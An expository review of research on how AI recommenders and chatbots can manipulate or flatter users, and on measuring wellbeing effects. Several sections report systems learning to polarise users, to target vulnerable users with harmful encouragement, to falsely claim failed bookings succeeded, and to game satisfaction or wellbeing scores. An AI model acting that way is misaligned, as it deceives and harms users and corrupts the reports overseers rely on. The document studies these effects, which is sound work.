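Researchers developed most of the theory for recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define *user tampering* as a system manipulating people's opinions to get more engagement from them later. To test for it, they imagine the same training in a world where recommendations can't affect preferences. If the system would have learned to recommend something different there, it is engaging in user tampering. Flattery that makes users want more flattery meets this definition.

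Their simulated recommender showed each user 30 articles in total, drawn from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. With left-leaning users, it used roughly the first quarter of the recommendations to infer their preferences. It then mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked but which hardened their views, and in the second half it got clicks by recommending left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-leaning users. This strategy only works if the system maximizes clicks over a long horizon, because recommending the unpopular articles loses clicks at first.

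The researchers had built the polarising effect into the simulated users, so the study can't show how strong it is in real people. The tampering also brought little extra reward. A crude program that recommended sources at random for ten rounds, then stuck with whichever had done best, earned similar rewards.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a more general argument. In one example, a system can turn a person called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first step at −100, but once he is a conspiracy theorist he scores every further step at +100, so the total is positive from the third step. The researchers also consider a simple setting in which a person can change in one way and can't change back. They prove that if the changed person would give higher average rewards in the long run, causing the change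 always produces more total reward over a long enough horizon.

But they also show that some harmful influence increases a system's reward only over a short horizon. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Systems that don't plan ahead

A system can also change people without any reward for doing so. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes simulations in which a recommender with a long horizon drove users' preferences towards a single point. A recommender that considered only the immediate response did so too, but less strongly.

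A system trained with a short horizon can also learn to act for later rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with a small game. In each round, a selfish move gains half a point immediately but loses a full point in the next round. An algorithm that counts only the current round should always choose the selfish move, and ordinary algorithms mostly did. When the researchers trained several learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, many learners gave up points now for points later, although each was still training on the current round alone. One simple algorithm did so in three of five runs even without this selection.

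In a simulated news service, the same selection made the system better at predicting clicks, but users' interests also shifted faster and further. Something similar could happen at a company that trains each model on single replies but releases whichever version gets the most users to return. The effect would probably be weaker, because the problem in the game was worse with large groups of learners, and companies compare fewer versions.

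*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a way that tracking can change a user with only a prediction and regular retraining. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The mathematics of one of their examples can be applied to mood. Suppose that 60% of people who write to an assistant at midnight would be sad the next day if the system had no effect on them. Suppose also that the system treats people as sadder when it predicts more sadness, and that this makes some of them sad:

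share who are sad = 60% + 0.3 × (prediction − 50%)

If the system predicts 60%, 63% end up sad. After the company retrains it on the new data, it predicts 63%, and 63.9% end up sad. The prediction and the outcome meet at about 64.3%, where further retraining no longer changes the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. The predictor would look accurate to the company, although its predictions had made an extra 4.3% of these people sad.

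Training that takes the system's own influence into account could make this worse. If it minimised the average squared error, the system would predict 75%, and 67.5% would end up sad. The prediction would be too high, but the error would be slightly smaller, because outcomes further from fifty-fifty are easier to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) also shows that a predictor can match outcomes closely and still have the largest error of any that could have been chosen, once its influence on people is counted. Accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a mood tracker is harmless.

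### Finding the users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training chatbots on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In one setting, the chatbot advised users tempted by things like drugs or violence. In another, it tried to book a trip using a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure.

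When every simulated user rewarded bad conduct, the chatbot learned within a few rounds of training to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had gone through. In the advice setting, the researchers then had only some users reward encouragement, and described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

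Conversations in the advice setting lasted one turn, so the chatbot couldn't gain from changing a user's later reactions. It learned which users already rewarded harmful encouragement. In a separate two-turn setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. They gave better ratings after trying it, and the chatbot learned to play down the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic. They also tried optimising over up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase.

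The safeguards only partly worked. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved scores on standard safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of the trip. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original.

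The experiment shows that training can teach a model to identify a small group of vulnerable users, but it doesn't show how many real users would reward such advice. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens later trained 11 models in versions of three of these settings, with half of the users rewarding harmful or sycophantic replies (*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, 2026). In the original advice setting, larger models exploited these users less (the correlation between model size and exploitation was −0.84). Larger models exploited them more when users asked a general chatbot about trying something harmful for the first time (0.81) or about politics (0.72).

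Eshuijs and colleagues traced this reversal to features such as the role the model plays and whether it has to infer a user's vulnerability. In the original advice setting, the model plays a therapist and gets an explicit description of the user, while in the other two it has to judge vulnerability from how the user writes. Larger models may be better at both refusing obviously harmful requests and noticing subtle cues. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest had 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for today's assistants.

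### Training on real ratings

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot by rewarding replies that real users were likely to mark with a heart emoji, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. Rewarding single replies this way can therefore be an indirect way of rewarding return visits.

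In a live test, giving users' heart reactions a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers trained the model too heavily for hearts, it began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use a heart to close a conversation. The part of the system that predicted hearts also tended to score refusals lower, even appropriate ones. The live test measured hearts, so it can't show whether users were better off.

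Newer research uses simulated reactions to train models. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses the activity logs of 2.5 million people to build a model that predicts likes, shares and comments. That model then guides the training of another model.

OpenAI had a more public failure with user ratings. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

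Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. It's still unclear how much the ratings contributed to the problem, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI didn't report a comparison with a version trained without the ratings. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

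In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that users tire of, but it could make things worse if flattery makes users want more of it.

### Is it manipulation?

Laws that ban manipulation depend on what the word means. Three common definitions are hidden influence, influence that bypasses a person's reason, and influence by someone who is indifferent to the person's interests. Farina's *From knowing too little to knowing too much* draws on elements of all three to discuss software that recognises emotions. In Farina's account, manipulated people can't see the reasons behind the influence, as Othello can't see Iago's, and the influence interferes with their ability to weigh their own motives. Following Klenk, Farina adds that manipulation can result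 from a lack of care, without intent.

The table applies the three definitions to a gentler tone, a withheld criticism and a message timed to loneliness.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Indifference to her interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant tells her gently that she was unfair | Yes, if she doesn't know that her mood affected the tone | Mostly no, because she still gets the verdict | Only if the tone serves to win approval |
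| The assistant leaves out the criticism | Yes, unless it says so | Unclear, because she can still reason but lacks a relevant fact | No if it is waiting for a better moment, yes if it is protecting its ratings |
| The assistant messages her when she is usually lonely | Yes, unless it explains the timing | Probably, if the message works by exploiting the loneliness | Yes if the purpose is to bring her back, no if it is to help her find company |

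The first definition is too broad because it includes ordinary tact, which people rarely announce. It also misses cases such as a message that says "you're often lonely on Sunday evenings, so I thought I'd write", which hides nothing and might work better for that reason.

The second definition depends on what counts as reason. Farina discusses philosophers who think emotions help people see what they value, and others who think moral judgments are emotions. On either view, appealing to someone's loneliness may change her judgment rather than bypass it. A lonely person also often has good reason to want company.

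Defining manipulation by indifference suits trained systems best, because it doesn't require anyone to have meant harm. We can test for indifference by looking at what the training rewarded. This is more reliable than asking the model, since the written reasoning of Williams and colleagues' chatbot almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. But indifference alone is too broad a definition, because a model may give correct spreadsheet formulas only to earn thumbs-ups, and nobody would call that manipulation.

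It seems best to call an influence manipulation only if it bypasses a person's judgment and nothing in the training would have discouraged it if it harmed her. By this standard, the gentler tone isn't manipulation. Withholding the criticism probably is, if the model learned to do so because criticism lowers ratings. The timed message probably is too, if it exploits her loneliness to get her to visit again.

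Researchers can test for a model's tendency to use manipulative techniques and, separately, for the effect of those techniques on people's beliefs and behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes this distinction. A model that rarely uses a recognisable technique could still have a large effect.

### Would a wellbeing score be safer?

A company could train on users' reports of their wellbeing instead of on hearts or return visits. The clear advantage is that someone who uses an assistant ten times a day and feels awful would count as a failure rather than a success.

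The incentive to change people would remain, however. Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider rewarding a system for how people feel at each moment, as they judge it at the time. The system can still gain by making people easier to satisfy. In one example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging healthy habits does. She ends up eating badly, yet she would truthfully report that she was satisfied.

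Training on each person's own preferences would have the same problem. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", where a user gradually adopts a system's objectives as her own preferences, so that the system then appears to be serving her.

The score could also rise without anyone feeling better. A model might learn to cheer the woman up just before a survey, or to lower her standard for a good week so that she rates an ordinary one higher. The average can also rise because unhappy people leave. If 100 users average 62 out of 100 and the ten unhappiest, who average 20, stop answering, the average of the rest is about 67. All of this can happen because training makes replies that lead to higher scores more common, whether or not users feel better.

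A wellbeing score is probably a better target than engagement, despite doubts about how well such scores measure wellbeing. But a company that trains on such a score needs some other way to check whether users are better off. It may be safer to keep the score out of training and use it only to decide whether to release a model. Even then, repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring version would gradually turn the score into a target.

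### Taking away the incentive

The most direct proposal is to stop rewarding a system for effects that run through the user's state. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call something *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, like a person's political beliefs. They draw a diagram of the causal routes from the system's action to its reward and remove the routes that pass through the delicate part. In effect, the calculation becomes

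path-specific reward = reward for the reply, if the user's state had developed as it would have after a default reply

If honesty is the default reply in the example with the sisters, flattery scores 5 every turn, as if the woman had never acquired a taste for it. Over five turns, flattery totals 25 and honesty totals 30, so training favours honesty.

To do the calculation, the company would need to know how she would have rated the fifth flattering reply if the first four hadn't changed her, and nobody can observe that. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments generally can't identify such effects beyond a single step. *Agent Incentives* (2021) adds that the diagrams depend on knowing which causal links exist, and that they can't show how strong an incentive is.

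The method also removes only the reward for changing the user. The system may still change her as a side effect, and the method relies on the assumption that such changes are unlikely to do harm. That may be true of most people's political beliefs, but it is doubtful for someone in distress, because feedback loops can amplify a mood. The method doesn't help users who liked flattery from the start.

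Other proposals limit how the system changes users. In their recommender study, Carroll and colleagues estimate how users' preferences would shift under a new system and penalise shifts that differ from "safe" ones, such as those that random recommendations would produce. In simulation, this avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged. But the penalty can also discourage harmless or welcome changes, and it isn't obvious what would serve as a safe baseline for an assistant, as random recommendations do for a recommender.

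Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This largely worked in their small game but failed in the simulated news service.

A company could also judge replies by the values a person had at the start. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the example of Charlie, who begins therapy with unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorses. A chatbot trained on his initial values might keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them.

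The paper compares eight such objectives and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective permits only behaviour that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as the system doing nothing. This would protect Bob from becoming a conspiracy theorist, but it could also stop a therapy chatbot from helping Charlie, because he might now object to a change he would later welcome.

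## Measuring wellbeing when measurement may change it

A company that wants to know whether its assistant is good for people will probably ask them. Suppose it has new users rate their anxiety when they sign up and again two weeks later, and the average falls. That could happen even if nobody's anxiety has changed, because people often answer a question differently the second time.

### Answers that change when people don't

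People tend to report more distress the first time they fill in a questionnaire than later. Psychologists call this *initial elevation*. The later drop is easy to confuse with real improvement, since people may join a study during a bad week and then feel better. In *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, Shrout, Stadler and colleagues separated the two by randomly choosing when people started answering.

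In one experiment, law graduates and their partners kept diaries around the date of the bar exam. Most couples started five weeks before the exam, but 34 started a week after it, when many graduates were on holiday. That day, the graduates who were just starting reported more morning anxiety, by 0.84 standard deviations, than those who had been keeping diaries for six weeks.

This gap doesn't show which group's answers were accurate, because six weeks of diary-keeping might have calmed people. Shrout and colleagues think the first answers were too high, partly because the diary-keepers' reported anxiety fell during the first week, when an approaching exam should have raised it. In a second experiment, students started on seven different dates before an exam, and each group's first report tended to be higher than the ones just after it.

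The distortion can be larger than the change researchers want to measure. Students' physical symptoms fell by 0.18 standard deviations from the day before the exam to the day after. If the students had started the study the day before the exam, their reports that day would have been 0.34 standard deviations higher, and the fall would have looked nearly three times as large.

*Bias in Self-Reports* (Anvari, Efendic and colleagues, 2023) found smaller effects in three online experiments with 5,285 people. Half the participants answered on two dates and the rest only on the second. For two of the experiments, the table shows how much higher first-time participants scored on the second date than those who had answered before.

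| What people rated | Time between dates | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious mood now | 1 day | 0.33 |
| Negative feelings now | 1 day | 0.26 |
| Positive feelings now | 1 day | 0.13 |
| Vigour now | 1 day | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Anxiety symptoms, past two weeks | 2 weeks | 0.12 |
| Depression symptoms, past two weeks | 2 weeks | 0.13 |
| Physical symptoms, past two weeks | 2 weeks | 0.12 |

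The gap in depression scores was 0.7 points (9.17 versus 8.47). A company that surveyed its users at sign-up and two weeks later could find an improvement of that size even if nobody felt better.

The remaining experiment tested whether answering actually calms people. On the first day, some participants rated how calm they felt, and on the second, everyone rated their anxiety for the first time. Those who had already taken a survey reported no less anxiety than the newcomers, which suggests that initial elevation is mostly a change in reporting. But the first survey left out the anxiety scale, so rating anxiety might itself still calm people.

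Not every study finds initial elevation. *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* analysed seven studies that used momentary assessment and found little sign of a consistent effect. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found no elevation. Anvari and colleagues object that the seven-study analysis compared people only with themselves, so a real worsening in mood could have hidden an elevation. Either way, the effect varies too much for a company to subtract a standard amount from its results.

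The meaning of a question can also change. Stone describes research in which people who repeatedly answered anxiety questions worked out what the questionnaire was about, and then set a higher threshold for calling themselves anxious. The woman who quarrelled with her sister might call herself "uneasy" on Monday because she is irritated, but by Friday use the word only for dread.

People also get bored with answering. In a study of 706 American adults that Stone discusses, the time people took to answer fell by 32% within a week, mostly over the first nine prompts. Practice could explain that, but in another study, the share of extremely fast answers, a common sign of carelessness, rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts in a week. Participants in a study lasting many months said they answered quickly to make the task bearable, and their answers became more neutral, which makes unhappy people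 look better and happy people look worse.

Others stop replying. The woman's average mood for the week will come out too high if she ignores a prompt on the night of the quarrel, and too low if she ignores one because she is having a good dinner with her sister. Statistical methods can fill some gaps from people's other answers, but they can't fully correct for gaps that depend on the feelings people didn't report.

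### Checking reports against a device

In *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 315 American adults wear a motion sensor on one thigh for a week and report their activity five times a day. The researchers randomly assigned people to describe either the past two hours or the past five minutes.

The sensor recorded about the same amount of activity all week, but the reports of people who recalled two-hour periods changed. On the first day they reported 15.2 more active minutes per hour than the sensor recorded, on the fourth day 11.9 more, and on the seventh 13.6 more. Without the sensor, researchers might have concluded that people became less active in the first half of the week.

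People recalling the past five minutes had a larger but steadier error. They reported 20.5 extra minutes per hour on the first day and 18.8 on the last, with no statistically reliable trend. Some of the excess arises because people may count washing up as light activity, while the sensor counted only stepping. A steady error distorts measurements of change less than a smaller error that varies over time. This favours asking about the present moment rather than the past few hours, though nobody knows whether the result holds for mood.

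The choice of questions can also determine whether a product seems to work. *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* (Webb, Hilt and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of measuring rumination, the habit of going over the same negative thoughts, in four trials of meditation apps with 412 people. Rumination improved by 0.77 standard deviations on questionnaires given before and after the trials, but by only 0.17 on prompts that asked about it several times a day during the trials.

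Initial elevation may have inflated the first figure, but it probably doesn't explain everything. The questionnaires also showed a larger difference between treatment groups than the prompts did (0.37 against 0.14), and an elevation that affected all the groups equally would have cancelled out in that comparison. The prompts measured improvement less reliably, which would make their effects look smaller. The two methods also gave different results for who had improved. Their measures of change correlated at 0.03 among adolescents and students and 0.20 among adults, neither reliably different from zero. Neither measure was just noise, though, because improvement on either one predicted improvement in depression.

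### Separating the effects

Initial elevation can bias studies that test the effect of daily mood questions by comparing users who get them with users who don't. The second group fills in its first questionnaire at the end of the study, so its distress scores may be too high, which would make the daily questions seem to have helped. Judging by Anvari and colleagues' results, this false benefit could be anywhere from nothing to about 0.3 standard deviations, which is as large as many of the real effects researchers look for.

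One remedy is to give both groups the final questionnaire at the start as well, although this means measuring the control group a little. Another is to use an outcome that requires no questions, such as whether people made a phone call they had been putting off. Randomly varying the number of prompts also makes everyone familiar with the questions, but it measures only the effect of asking more often.

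A company can also randomise how the assistant treats the same person at different times. Each time the woman opens the assistant, there is a 50% chance that it asks about her mood, and researchers compare what she does after it asks with what she does after it doesn't. To test replies in the same way, the system estimates her mood every time but uses the estimate in only a random half of its replies. Because researchers compare her only with herself, it doesn't matter that she is gloomier than other users.

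This design is weak because the effects of a question carry over to later days. Suppose that each mood question lifts her mood by one point that day, and that half of any lift remains the next day. If the assistant asked every day, her mood would settle 2 points higher (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If a daily coin flip decided whether it asked, days with and without a question would have about the same carry-over from earlier questions. The difference between them would therefore be 1 point, half of the full effect. The design also can't measure the effect of believing that the assistant tracks her mood, because she believes that on both kinds of day.

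The most informative design for a product trial crosses tracking with surveying. Researchers randomly assign users to four groups, with or without mood tracking and with or without regular surveys, and measure everyone's wellbeing at the end in the same way. These averages are invented:

| | No tracking | Tracking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regular surveys | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Regular surveys | 51 | 56 | 5 |

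An ordinary trial would survey everyone and find that tracking adds 5 points. After launch, when most users get no surveys, tracking would add only 2. The surveys might have prompted people to think about their moods and so make better use of what the assistant told them. If the group with both tracking and surveys had averaged 53 instead of 56, tracking would have added 2 points with or without surveys. The surveys would still have raised wellbeing by a point, but they would have done so with or without tracking, so the estimate for tracking would not have been biased. When a trial surveys tracked and untracked users equally, a real effect of the surveys biases the estimate only if it differs between the two groups.

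The drawback is the large sample required. In the example, the surveys add 3 points to the effect of tracking, which is 0.3 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 10. Because this is a difference between two differences, detecting it takes around 1,100 people, about four times as many as a simple difference of the same size.

### Advice from medical trials

In the MERIT guidance for medical researchers, French and colleagues describe a version of the four-group design in which the surveys come before treatment. They recommend it only when several warning signs suggest a serious problem, and they think the bias is small enough to ignore in many trials. But the warning signs fit a trial of a mood-tracking assistant fairly well. They include self-reported outcomes, outcomes concerning anxiety or behaviour, repeated measurement, participants who see their own results, and participants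 who know which treatment they are getting.

The guidance also explains why measurement can bias results in either direction. If only the people using a new assistant answer daily questions, any benefit from the questions will look like a benefit of the assistant. If the control group keeps a mood diary too, it gets part of the treatment, and the assistant will look less useful than it is.

French and colleagues recommend measuring all groups identically and avoiding measurements that resemble the treatment. These recommendations conflict for an assistant that asks about mood, because its questions are both a measurement and part of the treatment. Researchers can resolve the conflict by counting the questions as part of the treatment and measuring the outcome another way.

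Some of their other suggestions would be easy to adopt. Researchers can use records that exist anyway, ask only a random subset of participants the extra questions about how a treatment works, and plan any analysis of reactivity in advance. Some researchers take several measurements at the start and discard the first one or two, which should reduce initial elevation. French and colleagues also allow researchers to conceal what they are measuring, but only for strong scientific reasons, with ethical approval, and for as short a time as possible.

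### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, is a good test case. The researchers asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Participants rated their feelings before and after each day's conversation, and every week they answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

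By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The published coefficient for each change is 0.02 points. Even if that is a weekly figure, loneliness fell by less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain these changes, since every participant used a chatbot.

Initial elevation could also explain the fall in loneliness. Anvari and colleagues' smallest significant effect, 0.12 standard deviations, would be about 0.09 points on this scale, enough to account for the whole fall. Nobody has shown that initial elevation affects this loneliness questionnaire, but the fall is too small to rule it out.

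The surveys are less likely to bias comparisons between chatbots, because every group answered the same ones. After adjusting for time spent, people using either voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people using text, and 0.07 to 0.11 points less dependent on the chatbot. But the type of chatbot also affected how long people used it, from 4.35 minutes a day for text to 6.16 for the expressive voice. People who spent the same time with different chatbots may therefore have differed in other ways, despite the random assignment.

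The surveys might also have altered the chatbots' effects. A participant who has just rated her loneliness, and knows she will do so again next week, may notice that she is talking to software instead of ringing a friend. The trial has only the surveyed groups from the four-group example, so it can't show whether the chatbots would affect people in the same way if nobody asked them about loneliness.

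People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even allowing for their earlier scores. The researchers did not randomise time spent beyond the daily minimum, so this is a correlation. A break-up in the second week, for example, could make someone lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot.

Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 completed the study. The researchers excluded people who missed three days in a row, wrote too few messages or returned questionnaires late. Losses seem to have been fairly even across the nine groups, which kept 109 people on average and no fewer than 99 each. But the results come from people willing to complete a month of daily surveys for $100, who may react to surveys differently from people who aren't.

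### Why satisfaction ratings reward flattery

A company could avoid long questionnaires by asking users to rate each reply. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer just after reading it. If the assistant tells the woman she was unfair, she feels the sting at once, while any benefit comes later, perhaps when she makes up with her sister. The rating also leaves out any benefit to her sister, since only the user rates the reply.

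A user's rating also depends on her judgment, which the reply may have distorted. If the assistant persuades her that she did nothing wrong in a conflict, she will honestly rate its reply as accurate. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated agreeable replies higher, even though those replies made them less willing to repair the relationship. Better survey methods wouldn't remove this problem, because users already report their satisfaction correctly, and satisfaction is a poor measure of whether the reply was good for them.

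### Scoring the assistant instead

Researchers can also judge how the assistant behaves, without measuring users. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a code of conduct for assistants after consulting psychologists and people who work on platform safety. Under the code, an assistant should be open about not being human, should not manufacture intimacy or take the place of human relationships, and should not prolong conversations for their own sake.

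The researchers turned the code into 3,147 checks on replies to 969 opening messages. They took 322 of the messages from real conversations with ChatGPT and had AI models produce the other 647 by rewriting real ones. Another model then judged the replies of 26 models. Grok-4.7 failed the fewest checks, 13.8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. Together, the models failed 54% of the checks for unsolicited flattery.

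The researchers kept only checks that at least one of three older models had failed, so these rates don't represent ordinary conversations. The test is better suited to comparing models. It has no participants who could get bored, feel watched or give a higher score the first time, and a company can run it on a new version before anyone uses it. Most of the test covers only the first reply, but the researchers also tested 229 longer conversations. Models failed more often in those, and the overall pattern across models was similar.

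The test can't show whether following the code makes people better off, and Fang and colleagues' trial gives some reason for doubt. The trial's neutral voice was professional and emotionally distant, much as the code would recommend. Yet as daily use increased, socialising fell and compulsive use rose more steeply with the neutral voice than with text. Since people chose how long to talk, this is weak evidence against emotional distance, but it is a reason to test the code's assumptions on people. Under the code, an assistant also fails if it presents itself as able to comfort someone in distress. That rule may be wise for a user with friends to ring, but it is less obviously right for someone alone at midnight.

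### Reading conversations without asking

Software can also look for signs of wellbeing in what users have already written. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for emotional cues such as loneliness and dependence. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Most users rarely or never showed a given cue, but for a small number it appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time, these rates stayed level or fell for most users and rose for a minority.

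The classifiers didn't ask people anything, so questions couldn't have changed how they felt. The same is true of Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude. Neither study can show what caused the patterns it found, though, since either the assistant or an event such as a bereavement could make a user's messages more emotional.

The classifiers' accuracy is harder to establish. Phang and colleagues tested them on a small set of example conversations and expected some mistakes. They also surveyed users, but of the 4,076 who replied, only about 400 had held most of their conversations in English, the only language the classifiers covered. In this group, the classifiers found more emotional signs in the conversations of people who called ChatGPT a friend. This is encouraging, but both measures could miss a lonely person who uses the assistant only for spreadsheets and ignores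 surveys.

The assistant's replies also affect what is measured. If it asks warmly about the quarrel, the woman will write more about her feelings, and a classifier may count her as more distressed than if it had gone straight to the spreadsheet. Emotional language also varies for reasons unrelated to wellbeing. In an earlier sample of nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the randomised trial, text conversations contained the most emotional language overall. The difference in the earlier sample was therefore probably due more to who chose voice, and what they used it for, than to voice itself. Fang and colleagues suggest that people in the trial may have disclosed more by text because nobody nearby can overhear typing.

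Silent analysis raises a question of consent that surveys largely avoid, since people can decline to answer them. Phang and colleagues let only software read the conversations and stored only category labels, but they linked the labels to users' accounts to follow people over time. They believe users should be told about experiments on emotional wellbeing and choose whether to take part. Their platform analysis was observational, but a label like "lonely" is just as sensitive in an observational study as in an experiment.

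Asking permission, however, would tell users that software is checking their conversations for signs of loneliness, and some would write differently. In a trial of mood tracking, researchers could limit this problem by getting everyone's consent before randomly deciding whose moods the assistant will track. Both groups would then have the same reason to be guarded, so the comparison would still be fair. But the trial would include only people who had agreed, and those with the most painful things to say might be the most likely to refuse.

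## Showing, limiting or banning the estimate

A company can show users its estimate of their mood, restrict what the assistant does with the estimate, or try not to form one. Even if tracking can harm users, not forming an estimate has its own risk, because an assistant that takes no notice of how people are doing will miss those in danger.

### Noticing a crisis and acting on it

Nix (2026) reported in the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study published the same month, tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user messages and, for each conversation, approved a list of things a good final reply should do, weighted by importance. The table shows how much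 of that weight the models earned.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to usable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one item about pointing to help, such as naming a particular crisis service. Most of these incomplete replies still offered a route to human help. The 18% that offered none amount to about 6% of the recognised crises. The figure falls to about 2% if routes offered earlier in the conversation are counted, which is still a lot of people if the rate is similar in real use.

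The users were fictional, so the study can't show whether anyone would have called the number. The clinicians' reference replies received 98.7% of the weight, against 71.4% for the median model, but the comparison favors the reference replies because another model drafted them from the scoring list before clinicians revised them. The tested models never saw the list.

The results support having models notice distress, because a model can't respond to a crisis it has missed. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest overall score and scored only 20.2% on recognition. For most of the other models, though, the larger problem came after recognition, and a more accurate mood tracker wouldn't solve it.

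Better estimates may matter more when the danger is less obvious. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic in which models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than signs of disordered eating, which users described as discipline or fitness.

### Showing users the estimate

If the woman who quarrelled with her sister could see that the assistant had marked her as anxious, she could correct it and say she was furious. But she might instead accept the label, because people sometimes believe such readings even when they are made up.

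TalkTuner, an early dashboard from 2024, showed people a model's internal estimates of their age and other demographics and let them change the estimates. According to *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), users reported greater transparency and a better experience. But none of the estimates was of mood, and seeing a wrong age is unlikely to change how old someone feels.

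Karny and colleagues' own dashboard shows the chatbot's state instead of the user's. It reads six traits, including empathy and sycophancy, from a small Llama model's activations. The researchers randomly assigned 246 people to see no display, a fixed display, or one that changed with each message. After a ten-minute chat, participants rated how the chatbot behaved. Ratings from people with either display were 0.36 standard deviations closer to the model's internal scores than ratings from people without one, and the changing display helped more than the fixed one. People without a display also became more confident, without good reason, that they could predict the chatbot.

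This success is limited because the study graded people against the same scores that the changing display had shown them. One participant ignored the display and gave the chatbot the highest possible empathy rating, although its internal empathy score was negative on every turn. The researchers count this as a large error, but the participant may have judged the replies correctly. The researchers acknowledge that the replies read as supportive, and they had validated the scores mainly against written instructions to the chatbot rather than people's judgments of real conversations.

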